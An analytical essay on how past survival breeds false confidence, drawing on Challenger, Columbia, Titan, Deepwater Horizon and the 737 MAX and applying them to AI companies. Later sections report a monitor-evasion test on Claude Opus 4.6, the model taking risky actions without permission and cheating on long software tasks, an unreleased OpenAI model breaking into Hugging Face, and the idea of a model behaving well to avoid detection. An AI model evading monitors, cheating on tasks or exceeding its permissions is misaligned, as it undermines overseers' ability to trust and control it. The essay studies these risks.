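OpenAI's published figures show how hard the judgement is. A second AI model checked every exchange about biology and decided whether the answer was safe to show. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, this monitor caught 84% of the dangerous ones, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. Ordinary traffic would be easier to classify, and an attacker would also have to get past the model's own training and avoid a ban. Whether 84% is enough depends on how often attackers would try and how reliable the other safeguards are, both of which are hard to know. *Risky Business*, a commentary from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for assigning the High rating without definitive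 evidence, but left open whether the company's framework would prevent misuse.

Thiokol had to convince NASA that its motors were safe. Outside experts tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but each company had to convince only itself that its models were safe. Perrigo points out that Anthropic judged its own compliance with its policy and faced no external penalty for getting that wrong, except to its reputation.

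## When past survival is taken as proof of safety

An organisation that has to convince only itself that a launch is safe can usually point to its record. By January 1986 NASA had launched 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle. Several of those flights had caused damage that the design did not allow for, and managers had come to see their safe return as evidence that the damage was harmless.

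In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the name "normalisation of deviance" to the process by which repeated survival turns a known anomaly into an accepted one. "Deviance" here means a departure from the design standard, whether or not anyone has misbehaved. Vaughan spent years reading the papers of NASA's flight reviews. According to Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol and Leon Ray of NASA's Marshall center, two engineers who knew the booster joints well, taught her the technology.

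She found the same cycle repeating from one launch to the next:

1. Engineers find damage that the design does not allow for.
2. They report it officially as a possible danger.
3. They study it and conclude that it is unlikely to become bad enough to matter.
4. Managers accept it as a tolerable risk.
5. The shuttle flies and comes back.

When the damage recurs, the engineers compare it with what they accepted last time instead of with the original design. If it is a little worse but still seems survivable, they accept that too and it becomes the next baseline, so the standard can fall a long way without anybody proposing to lower it.

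### O-ring damage from 1981 to 1985

Thiokol relied on past success when it designed the joint, modelling it on the joint of an older military rocket with an excellent record. But the shuttle's booster was wider, its pressure was a third higher and its joint was more flexible, according to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in *Power to Explore*, a NASA history of Marshall. In a 1977 test, engineers filled a booster with fluid at one and a half times its ignition pressure. They expected the pressure to tighten the joint, but the joint opened and both O-rings leaked.

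Thiokol pointed out that the rings had leaked only in the last few of 20 pressure cycles, and counted the test as a success. Ray and his superior, John Miller, disagreed. In January 1978 they warned of a possible catastrophic failure and asked for a redesign. Marshall's managers kept the design, mainly because full test firings of the motor continued to go well.

The shuttle then began to fly. After recovering the boosters from the sea, engineers examined the O-rings in the field joints and in another joint, where the nozzle was attached. These were the main findings:

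| Flight | What engineers found | What Marshall and Thiokol concluded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had scorched one primary ring through a hole in the protective putty | Chilling the putty before assembly would solve the problem |
| February 1984 | Gas had eroded primary rings in two field joints and a nozzle joint | Some erosion was acceptable |
| January 1985 | At 53°F, soot had passed the primary rings in four joints, and heat had damaged a backup ring in a field joint for the first time | The weather had been exceptional, and the backup ring had worked |
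| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed, and gas had eroded the backup | A leak test before the flight had used too little pressure to reveal a faulty ring |
| October 1985 | Gas had blown past the primary rings in two field joints | This was within previously accepted experience |
| November 1985 | Gas had eroded the primary rings in both nozzle joints | There were no anomalies to report |

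The most important change in the standard followed the flight of February 1984. Until then, the standard had allowed no erosion. Marshall's review board now calculated that erosion on the next flight could reach at most 0.090 inches. The board accepted the risk because a ring had still sealed in a laboratory test with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion, 0.005 inches more than the calculated maximum.

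By the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's managers were arguing that a primary ring could withstand three times the worst erosion seen on the coldest flight. Richard Feynman denied that this was a safety factor of three. In a passage quoted in Allinson's *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (1998), he compared it to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge is still standing, but its design has failed because the beam should not have cracked at all.

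Thiokol also had a computer model of O-ring erosion, which indicated that gas was unlikely to burn through a sealed ring. The model was based on data from flights and tests that had all ended without disaster, so it had little chance of predicting one.

Damage was meanwhile becoming more common because of a change in testing whose effect nobody had calculated. Before each flight, technicians blew compressed gas between the rings to check that they would seal. They gradually raised the pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, and the higher pressure blew holes in the putty through which jets of hot gas could reach the rings. Nozzle joints had problems on 12% of flights at the lowest test pressure and 88% at the highest. Engineers found damage in the field joints on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights after the pressure went up. The early flights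 were therefore poor evidence about the later ones, even those launched in warm weather.

After the O-ring damage of April 1985, Marshall imposed a launch constraint, which barred further flights until engineers had fixed the problem or shown it to be safe. Larry Mulloy, the booster manager, waived the constraint for six flights in a row, ending with Challenger's. On January 23, 1986, five days before the launch, a Marshall report listed the problem as closed because Thiokol had a plan to improve the seals. Marshall's booster managers later called the closure an error. Two years after the accident, Mulloy thought that if the engineers had made one fatal mistake, it was accepting the April 1985 damage.

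Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why the pattern was much harder to see at the time than it is in a table. The signals were mixed, because a damaged flight was often followed by one with little or no damage. Some were weak, like those of January 1985, which engineers blamed on freak weather. By late 1985 the signals were routine, and engineers took the repetition as a sign that they understood the joint. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, each repair also seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

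### Columbia

NASA redesigned the joints after the Challenger accident, but a similar pattern was developing with the insulating foam on the shuttle's external fuel tank. The design rules did not allow debris to hit the orbiter during launch. Foam broke off on most flights anyway, and after the first flight technicians replaced more than 300 heat-shield tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in 2003 that NASA began to treat foam damage as routine maintenance because shuttles kept returning safely despite it. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit a booster. Managers ordered a study of the cause but launched two more shuttles before it was finished.

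The space shuttle Columbia took off on January 16, 2003. Film of the launch showed a large piece of foam hitting the left wing about 82 seconds after liftoff. Engineers asked three times for images of the wing in orbit, which would probably have required military equipment, but managers did not pursue any of the requests.

Without images, the engineers estimated the damage using Crater, a model based on tests with small pieces of debris. The piece that hit Columbia was hundreds of times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, but the engineers discounted this because the model had overestimated damage in the past. This was reasonable for small debris, but nobody knew whether Crater would overestimate or underestimate the damage from something so large. Crater also modeled damage to tiles, but the foam had hit the wing's leading edge, which was made of a different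 material.

Columbia broke up on February 1 as it re-entered the atmosphere, and all seven astronauts died. A few days later the shuttle programme manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a similar piece of foam at a press conference and said he doubted that foam could have caused the accident. "We were comfortable with it," he said. That July, investigators fired a piece of foam at a section of the wing's leading edge and made a hole about 16 inches across.

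The shuttle had already launched by the time anyone saw the film, but the managers still had to decide whether to get images of the wing. Doing so would have taken little effort compared with what was at stake, and the board judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible. Because the managers believed that foam was harmless, they saw no point in the images, and so they didn't get the evidence that could have corrected that belief.

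The board found the organisational causes of the two accidents strikingly similar. This finding supports Vaughan's theory less than it appears to because, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she wrote most of the relevant chapter of the board's report.

### Whether the managers knew what they were risking

Many people who learned about the teleconference before the Challenger launch concluded that the managers knew the launch was dangerous and went ahead to protect the schedule. Vaughan calls this the "amoral calculator" explanation and rejects it. She found that the managers had followed NASA's procedures, including those for waivers. NASA had also stopped flights over problems it recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. In a passage reproduced in *O-rings and production pressure* (2019), she adds that even NASA's most outspoken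 critics, including Boisjoly and his Thiokol colleague Allan McDonald, did not accuse anyone of knowingly breaking safety rules to meet the schedule.

Boisjoly and McDonald were still much harsher about the decision than she was. Boisjoly called the Thiokol managers' private discussion during the teleconference an "unethical decision-making forum". McDonald described the commercial pressure on Thiokol in his 2009 memoir. NASA was considering a second supplier and had delayed signing a large contract, which together could have cost Thiokol more than a billion dollars. *O-rings and production pressure*, which is largely about the memoir, concludes that senior people at NASA and Thiokol put business ahead of safety.

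Allinson objects to Vaughan calling the launch a mistake because he thinks this excuses the people responsible. He points out that NASA had chosen the booster design that ranked last of four for engineering, that its leaders had cut spending on safety, and that nobody told the crew about the O-rings. Thiokol could also earn up to 14% of its contract's value for saving money and delivering on time, but at most 1% for its safety record. It did face a large penalty if a mission failed.

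Some of the managers' later behaviour also looks bad. Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026) recounts that Judson Lovingood, a shuttle manager at Marshall, testified at the commission's first public hearing that Thiokol had recommended launching, and that he mentioned some concern about the cold but left out the engineers' objections. However, a manager who had honestly believed the launch was safe might also have been evasive after seven deaths.

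The amoral calculator explanation has a serious weakness, at least for NASA. A manager who cared only about the schedule and knew the chance of disaster was about 13% would have waited a few days for warmer weather, because losing a shuttle stopped all flights for more than two and a half years. So the managers must have thought the risk was much smaller, and Vaughan's account explains how they came to think so.

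Her account fits Thiokol's managers less well. They first supported their engineers' recommendation not to launch, then reversed it after half an hour. That change was too sudden to be explained only by a belief that had developed over five years, but pressure from an important customer could probably explain it. Allinson is also right that sincerity is not a complete defence. People responsible for others' lives have a duty to check a convenient belief, and Marshall's managers had years to do so.

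### How people judge a lucky escape

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether people learn from such events. They asked participants to evaluate the fictional manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager was short of time, and so had skipped a review by colleagues and had not investigated a possible design flaw.

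Every participant read about the same decisions, but the ending varied. In one version the mission succeeded without any problems. In another the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in a favourable position. In the third the sun was in the wrong position and the spacecraft was lost. Participants judged the manager about as favourably after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, and less favourably after the loss.

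This is outcome bias, but participants also overlooked what the near miss revealed. Suppose the manager had thought there was a 10% chance that the flaw was real, and that a real flaw would destroy the spacecraft whenever the sun was in the wrong position, which is half the time. The risk before launch was then 5%. After a trouble-free mission, the manager could conclude that there was no flaw. After the lucky escape, the manager would know the flaw was real, and an identical spacecraft would have a 50% chance of being lost. Participants rated the two missions alike, although the trouble-free mission should have lowered their estimate of the risk and the near miss should have raised it.

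Dillon and Tinsley also studied what people choose next, by asking participants whether to drive a simulated Mars rover on through bad weather that might wreck it. Those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms were more willing to take the risk than those who didn't, although both groups were given the same odds of damage. Earlier survival would have been a fair reason to lower an estimate if the odds had been unknown, but it added no information here because participants already had the odds.

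With Matthew Cronin, they later found that the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), people took fewer precautions the next time if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern appeared in scenarios about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water drilling. These exercises had little at stake, so they don't show how large the effect would be at a real flight review, but they do suggest that the wording of a report matters. Marshall's phrase "within experience base", for example, described O-ring damage as something the shuttle had survived.

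### What a clean record proves

Twenty-four flights without a loss are real evidence of safety. If the shuttle had failed one time in four, the chance of such a record would have been only about one in a thousand. But the record fits many lower failure rates quite well. Let p be the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight, and suppose that it never changes. The chance of surviving n flights in a row is

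(1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of losing a shuttle on each flight | Chance of 24 flights without a loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 11.7% | 5% |

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 11.7%, found by solving (1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05 for p. If the true rate were any higher, 24 flights in a row would all succeed less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of flights gives a quick approximation of the bound, 12.5%. After 24 successful flights, the record alone could not rule out a one in ten chance of disaster on each flight.

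The 24 safe flights also could not settle the disagreement between NASA's managers, who put the risk of loss per flight at about 1 in 100,000, and its engineers, who put it at roughly 1 in 100. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would have favoured the managers' figure by only 56% to 44% after those flights. Lowering the 95% upper bound on the risk to 1 in 100 would have taken 299 flights without a loss, or more than 12 years at the 24 launches a year that NASA was aiming for. Lowering it to 1 in 100,000 would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss.

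A clean record can also mislead because organisations that suffer a disaster often stop operating. Suppose 100 companies each run a machine that has a 1 in 25 chance of a fatal accident every time it is used. After 24 uses of each machine, about 38 companies will have perfect records. Each of those 38 could sincerely offer its record as proof that its machine is safe, although all 100 machines are equally dangerous.

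### When the next trial is different

These calculations assume that the next trial is like the earlier ones. If the agriculture ministry had safely released 24 species of beetle that eat thistles, it would have learned something about the next thistle-eater, but very little about a beetle whose relatives eat beans. Challenger's last launch was much colder than any before it, so even 300 successful flights in warm weather would have left the risk at 31°F largely unknown.

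A machine can also weaken while the conditions stay the same. OceanGate took passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible, Titan. Titan's hull was made of carbon fibre, an unusual material for a vessel meant to withstand deep-sea pressure repeatedly. OceanGate did not have the design independently certified. It relied partly on sensors that measured strain in the hull and detected the sound of breaking fibres.

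On July 15, 2022, as Titan was returning from the wreck, those on board heard a loud bang, but everyone survived. On later dives, the sensors recorded a change in how the hull responded to pressure, according to a 2025 US Coast Guard report. Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, thought the hull had shifted in its frame. The company did not properly investigate the change and kept diving. It then stored Titan outdoors through a Canadian winter. On June 18, 2023, the hull imploded on another dive to the wreck, killing Rush and the four others aboard.

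If a hull gradually breaks down with use, each dive tests its strength but also weakens it, so even after many safe dives, the next may be more dangerous than the first. OceanGate's sensors had given a warning about the hull's present condition, which was much stronger evidence than the safe return of earlier dives, but the company failed to act on it.

### The argument applied to AI companies

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are prone to the same drift. They identify four mechanisms from Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and look for each one in AI development.

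- **Production pressure.** Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like an obstacle, so people who want to slow down have to prove their case.
- **False assurance from prior success.** Each model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next one, even though the next one is more capable.
- **Structural secrecy.** Safety researchers, product teams and executives work separately, and a worrying finding may not reach the people who decide.
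- **Erosion of independent oversight.** Companies write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and judge whether they have complied.

The paper admits that it has no direct proof of drift. Safety researchers have left and companies have repeatedly rewritten their safety policies, which is consistent with drift but also with organisations that are learning. The paper also acknowledges that an eroded O-ring is much easier to inspect and measure than a flaw in an AI model, and that AI companies know far more about these dangers than NASA did in 1986. It treats companies and governments as more alike than they are.

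Their three cases are also all disasters. As they say, such cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends badly.

The most useful part of the paper is a proposed test of whether companies are learning or drifting. Companies that are learning would change their policies when new safety evidence appears, while those that are drifting would change them following competitors' moves and generally loosen the rules. OpenAI's decision to rewrite its framework after one of its models broke into Hugging Face would count as learning if the new rules are stricter. Nobody has yet run the test across the industry.

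### Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessor

In early 2026, Anthropic made an argument from past survival in enough detail for outsiders to check. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* assesses whether the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 might misuse its access inside an organisation in a way that made a later catastrophe more likely. The report puts the risk at "very low but not negligible".

Part of the argument concerns the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. Many people had used it, sometimes for important work, and researchers had searched for signs that it was pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic would have expected to see warning signs if the model had been doing so consistently, and it saw none. Opus 4.6 was similar in training and abilities, so it was unlikely to have such goals either. Anthropic combined this argument with tests of the new model's behaviour, evidence about the limits of its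 abilities, and safeguards such as monitoring.

Anthropic was much more explicit than NASA about the limits of this reasoning. It warned that the same argument could not be used to show that all its future models would be safe, and it listed developments that would cast doubt on its conclusions. In one test, a model tries to complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning, and Anthropic said that a score above 60% would clearly be concerning. Because Anthropic set this threshold in advance, it is harder to relax unnoticed than a limit based on the most recent outcome.

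One of the other conditions is less secure because it compares each new model with the previous model that the report covers. It applies if the new model has at least five times as much reinforcement learning, or an equivalent jump in its initial training. Three successive fourfold increases would not trigger it, although together they amount to a 64-fold increase. The fixed score on the hidden-task test offers some protection against this, as does another condition that compares new models' reasoning ability with that of Opus 4.6.

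In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk was very low but found several parts of the argument weak. It thought the changes in scale and training since Opus 4.5 might be so large that the older model's good behaviour gave no strong assurance about the new one. METR classed this as a minor issue because the conclusion had other support. But it had access to unpublished information, including details of those changes, so its doubt about the similarity of the two models deserves considerable weight.

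METR was more critical of the evidence about what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. For this, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting tools. Three initially said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model could do it. METR suspected that the follow-up might have pressured the five employees. They may instead have misunderstood the question at first, but if a company checks only the unwelcome answers, its errors will tend to favour release. METR recommended stricter tests that could show what the model was unable to do.

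Opus 4.6 also had known anomalies. It sometimes took risky actions without permission, and it cheated in more than 10% of its attempts at one set of long software tasks that METR gave it. Anthropic thought that an eagerness to finish assigned work explained the unwanted behaviour it had found well, and that the behaviour did not suggest a hidden goal. This explanation is plausible, and METR did not consider the behaviour strong evidence of a hidden goal. But METR was concerned that the tests might have missed other problems, particularly if the model could tell when it was being tested. Engineers had a plausible explanation for most of the O-ring damage too. An explanation is safer to rely on if it predicts what the model will not do, because people can then test whether it is wrong.

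METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. The strength of that evidence depends on the kind of failure. Suppose a model did something alarming and obvious in one of every 100,000 tasks. In a million tasks, we would expect ten such incidents, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 20,000. A few weeks without a major incident are therefore strong evidence against misbehaviour that is fairly common and easy to notice, and much stronger evidence than 24 shuttle flights could provide.

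Months without an incident are far weaker evidence against sabotage that is rare, well hidden, or harmful only much later. Anthropic acknowledged that a model could in principle behave well for months to avoid being caught. It thought this very unlikely at the current level of ability, since earlier models would probably have tried something similar and failed visibly. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that earlier models were less able to hide, and it becomes weaker if abilities improve quickly between releases.

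The quiet weeks also couldn't inform the original decision, because Anthropic had to release the model to observe them. They could properly support keeping Opus 4.6 available, and they give some information about a successor that closely resembles it. Anthropic's judgments would drift if it assessed each later model by its resemblance to the one before and stopped measuring the total change since Opus 4.6.

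## Carrying on because the plan is under way

By the time the technician finds eggs on the bean plants, the ministry has spent four years breeding beetles and its staff are loading them onto lorries. The years of work and the loading already under way both put pressure on the director to release the beetles, but in different ways.

Escalation of commitment is putting more into a course of action because of what one has already put in, despite bad news about it. She would be doing this if she approved the release so that four years of work would not go to waste. Plan continuation is carrying on with the original plan after conditions have changed enough to call for another. Suppose a late frost has killed most of the weed since the ministry chose the date. The staff may go on loading lorries because the release is scheduled and nobody has asked whether the beetles will have enough to eat.

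Someone who escalates has usually seen the bad news and has a past decision to defend, whereas someone who continues a plan may have nothing to defend and has simply not noticed that the reasons for it no longer apply. Replacing the director might therefore cure escalation, but a new director would face the same schedule and might carry on with the plan too. It can be hard to tell from outside which is happening. Montgomery kept Arnhem as his objective while reports of panzer divisions accumulated, which could have been either.

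The four years do not appear in the stopping threshold, p0 + C/L, because C covers only what the ministry would lose by waiting from now on. Past spending can still matter indirectly. If the beetles are already bred, the ministry has only the lorries left to pay for, so a release may be worthwhile even if nobody would start the programme today. Finishing an expensive project is therefore not in itself a sign of escalation.

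### Staw's experiment

The psychologist Barry Staw tested escalation in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play the financial vice president of a struggling company. Half chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, and the other half learned that somebody else had chosen. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had done well over the next five years and the rest that it had done badly, and asked them all to divide another $20 million between the two divisions.

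Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it fail gave that division about $13 million, while the other three groups gave the chosen division between $8 million and $10 million. The difference probably came from a wish to justify the earlier decision. Giving a failing division more money can be sensible, since it may need the research, but students who saw the same bad results without having made the first choice gave much less.

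The effect is less dependable than its fame suggests. *Escalation Bias: Does It Extend to Marketing?* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports seven comparisons with 365 people, including three repeats of Staw's experiment, that showed little sign of the effect.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, combined several decades of such research. It found evidence that escalation was caused by personal responsibility for the first decision, money already spent, threats to the decider's self-image, and conflicts of interest in which a manager gains from continuing even if the company does not. People escalated less when they had information about other uses for the money. Most of these effects were modest, and researchers had studied individuals in laboratories far more than groups under pressure from colleagues.

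### Pilots who keep going

The best evidence on plan continuation comes from airline cockpits, where recorders preserve what the crew did. Judith Orasanu and her colleagues at NASA examined decision errors that US investigators had identified in airline accidents. In *Errors in Aviation Decision Making* (1998), they classed about three quarters of these errors as plan continuation, in which the crew kept to the original plan despite cues that suggested changing it. The cues were often ambiguous and worsened gradually, so the plan did not plainly stop making sense at any single moment.

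In June 1999, an American Airlines crew continued towards Little Rock, Arkansas, as a thunderstorm reached the airport. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and 11 people died.

Accident files don't record how often crews do the same thing and land safely. In 1999, Dale Rhoda and Margo Pawlak of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared radar tracks of ordinary traffic near Dallas with storm data. Aircraft flew into the storm in 1,310 of 1,952 encounters with thunderstorms, or about two-thirds. Pilots were more likely to do so if they were following another aircraft or running more than 15 minutes late.

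Landing is the clearest case because the rule is explicit. If an aircraft below a set height is too fast, too high or badly lined up, the approach is "unstable" and the crew must go around, which means climbing away and trying again. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) found that roughly 3.5% to 4% of approaches were unstable and that crews went around in only about 3% of those, or about one in every 1,000 approaches overall.

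Nearly all crews who continue an unstable approach land without harm, but this is weak evidence that they are right and the rule is wrong. Suppose an unstable approach has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in a crash that does $1.5 billion of harm, and going around cuts the chance to 1 in 500,000. Going around then reduces the expected loss by $12,000. If it costs $3,000 in fuel and time, it is the better choice, even though 99,999 of every 100,000 crews who landed anyway would be fine. These figures are invented, but real ones would have to be very different for the usual safe landing to be a good argument against the rule.

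A go-around also has dangers. The Foundation found that about one in ten reports of go-arounds described a potentially hazardous result, such as running low on fuel. A crew with little fuel and a storm closing in behind may be right to land from an imperfect approach. Some unstable approaches also become stable before landing. The Foundation accepted part of the pilots' case and recommended revising both the definition of a stable approach and the height at which it applies. Hardly any crews followed the old rule, so it gave little protection, but a looser rule is an improvement only if crews follow it.

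### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was preparing to leave BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. According to *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the presidential commission on the disaster, the well was about six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget.

Heavy drilling mud was holding down the oil and gas. The crew planned to replace much of the mud with seawater, which is lighter, and the cement at the bottom of the well would then have to keep the oil and gas out. To check the cement, they ran a negative-pressure test, in which they released the pressure in the well, closed the well and watched the gauge. In a sealed well, the pressure stays at zero.

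Each time the crew released the pressure in the drill pipe, it rose again, finally to 1,400 pounds per square inch. But a second pipe into the well, the kill line, showed no pressure and no flow. Both pipes led to the same space, so their readings should have matched.

Somebody on the rig attributed the raised pressure in the drill pipe to a "bladder effect", in which mud above a closed rubber seal was supposedly pressing down on the fluid below. BP's supervisors had the crew repeat the test on the kill line, saw no flow for half an hour, and at about 8 p.m. accepted the test as a success. The crew began pumping in seawater. Gas reached the rig and exploded shortly before 10 p.m., killing 11 people. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

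The bladder effect would have raised the pressure in both pipes, so it could not explain the difference between them, and the experts the commission consulted rejected it. A leaking well with a blocked kill line would have produced both readings. Repeating the test on the kill line could not rule that out, because a blocked pipe would show no flow no matter how badly the well was leaking.

The people reading the gauges seem to have taken for granted that the cement was good and treated the test as a step to complete before the next one, which is closer to plan continuation than to escalation. The budget was overspent, but they had not chosen it, and they spent hours on the test. They also had little guidance, since neither the government nor the industry had a standard procedure for running the test or reading the result.

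The rig cost BP about $1 million a day, so six more hours of checks would have cost about $250,000. BP later put its total losses from the disaster at roughly $65 billion. On those figures, the checks would have been worthwhile even if they lowered the chance of a blowout by only 4 in a million.

### The 737 MAX between the two crashes

On Deepwater Horizon, somebody at least had to order the next step, whereas an aircraft already in service keeps flying unless somebody grounds it.

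On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. On November 7, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for dealing with the fault while Boeing worked on new software.

In early December 2018, FAA staff estimated that without a change to the software, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, which they expected to grow to some 4,800 aircraft and fly for 30 to 45 years. The MAX stayed in service until after its second fatal crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines flight on March 10, 2019, which killed 157 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives made the analysis public in December 2019.

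Nobody proposed to fly the aircraft unchanged for decades, so the FAA's decision is easier to defend than it looks from the total of fifteen crashes. That total is equivalent to about one crash for every 9,000 to 14,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. If 350 aircraft flew for the six months it might take to finish the software, the chance of another crash would be between 1% and 2%. That is very high for an airliner, but an official could have thought it tolerable for a short time.

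The forecast assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly to the fault, but the evidence for this was poor. The same Lion Air aircraft had suffered the same fault on the previous day's flight, and that crew had coped, apparently with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. One of the two crews had therefore failed. Two flights are too few to establish a rate, and neither crew had the new procedure, but if even one crew in ten failed, the chance of another crash within six months would rise to about 15%. The Ethiopian crew began the procedure by cutting electrical power to the tail, but then could not move the tail surface by hand.

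China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and European regulators followed a day later. The FAA said it had no basis for a grounding, then ordered one on March 13, citing new evidence that the two flights were similar. Until then it had let the MAX keep flying unless it was shown to be unsafe, although its procedures for new aircraft required the manufacturer to show that they were safe.

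Leaving something in service is a go decision that people make again every day, usually without a meeting. An AI company that learns something worrying about a model already online faces the same daily decision, because the model will keep answering users until someone decides to stop it.

### How rivalry adds pressure

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 because Airbus was winning large orders for a more efficient version of its A320. To make the new aircraft attractive, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to switch to it. The company therefore had a direct financial reason to treat MCAS as a minor change.

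In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik described a game that shows how rivals can trap each other. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their own bid. Someone who has bid 90 cents and hears a bid of 95 will lose 90 cents by stopping. If they bid a dollar and the rival gives up, they lose nothing. But the rival then faces the same choice, and the bidding can go well past a dollar. Each new bid is a reasonable way to limit the loss from earlier bids, but the bidders made a mistake by joining the auction without setting a limit.

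In the auction, a bidder who stops at least ends the harm to themselves. AI companies often make the stronger claim that nobody would benefit if one company stopped alone.

### The argument that stopping alone is useless

Anthropic gave a version of this argument in the February 2026 revision of its safety policy. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. The danger to the public comes from all the most capable AI models together, whoever builds them.
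2. If one company stops, its rivals will carry on at about the same pace.
3. Stopping alone therefore removes little of the danger.
4. A company that stops also falls behind, and loses its ability to do safety research and to influence its rivals.
5. If that company is more careful than the others, its absence makes the world less safe.

The premise that danger comes from all models together is right for some dangers. If three companies sell equally good help with hacking, criminals lose little when one withdraws. But the premise is wrong for harm that a model does during its own training or testing. OpenAI's unreleased model would not have broken into Hugging Face if OpenAI had not been running it, whatever other companies were doing. A company that pauses to fix its own containment removes that danger.

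The claim that rivals will carry on regardless predicts how they would act after seeing the company stop, which might itself influence them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if those talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Nobody knows whether such a signal would work, since a rival might pause too or use the time to catch up.

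A front-runner's influence is also harder to assess than the argument implies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that good practices spread between companies because they attract staff and customers. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it works best for the leading company. But he also accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company behind the leader still has some influence. A careful company could therefore do harm by staying in front and some good from a little way behind. Whether its presence is a net benefit depends on how large these effects are, which nobody has measured.

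The length of a pause also matters. Even if a company that stopped for years would become irrelevant, a six-week pause might still be useful. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial, since leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same month, reported that OpenAI had also paused in September "at a real competitive cost". Neither company dropped out of the race. These cases show that a company can stay in the race after a short delay, but they are little evidence about long ones.

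A delay also has to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or cheating. He now believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. The US lead over China is much shorter, so on his estimate American companies could not wait long enough without an agreement with China, even if they all waited together.

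Suppose two companies face a 10% chance of disaster if both go on, 9% if only one stops and 1% if both stop. Each considers the loss from stopping as bad as 3 percentage points of risk. A company that expects its rival to go on will also go on, because stopping would reduce the risk by only 1 point. If it expects its rival to stop, it will stop too, because that would reduce the risk by 8 points. Both would be better off if they stopped together, but they don't because neither knows what the other will do.

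Given these numbers, the argument is as good a reason to seek an agreement that each side can check as it is not to stop alone. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, accepts the case against stopping alone. He told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take more than "a unilateral temporary pause", and called on governments to step in (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*). OpenAI likewise complained in November that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards. In practice, each company can easily point to the others as its reason for not stopping and ignore the case for an agreement, so all of them continue.

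### OpenAI's 2025 clause on rivals

The same argument now appears in the companies' written rules. A company that nears a limit it set for itself can change its plan or change the limit. Changing the limit can be right, as it may have been for unstable approaches, but a company that only wanted to continue would also change it.

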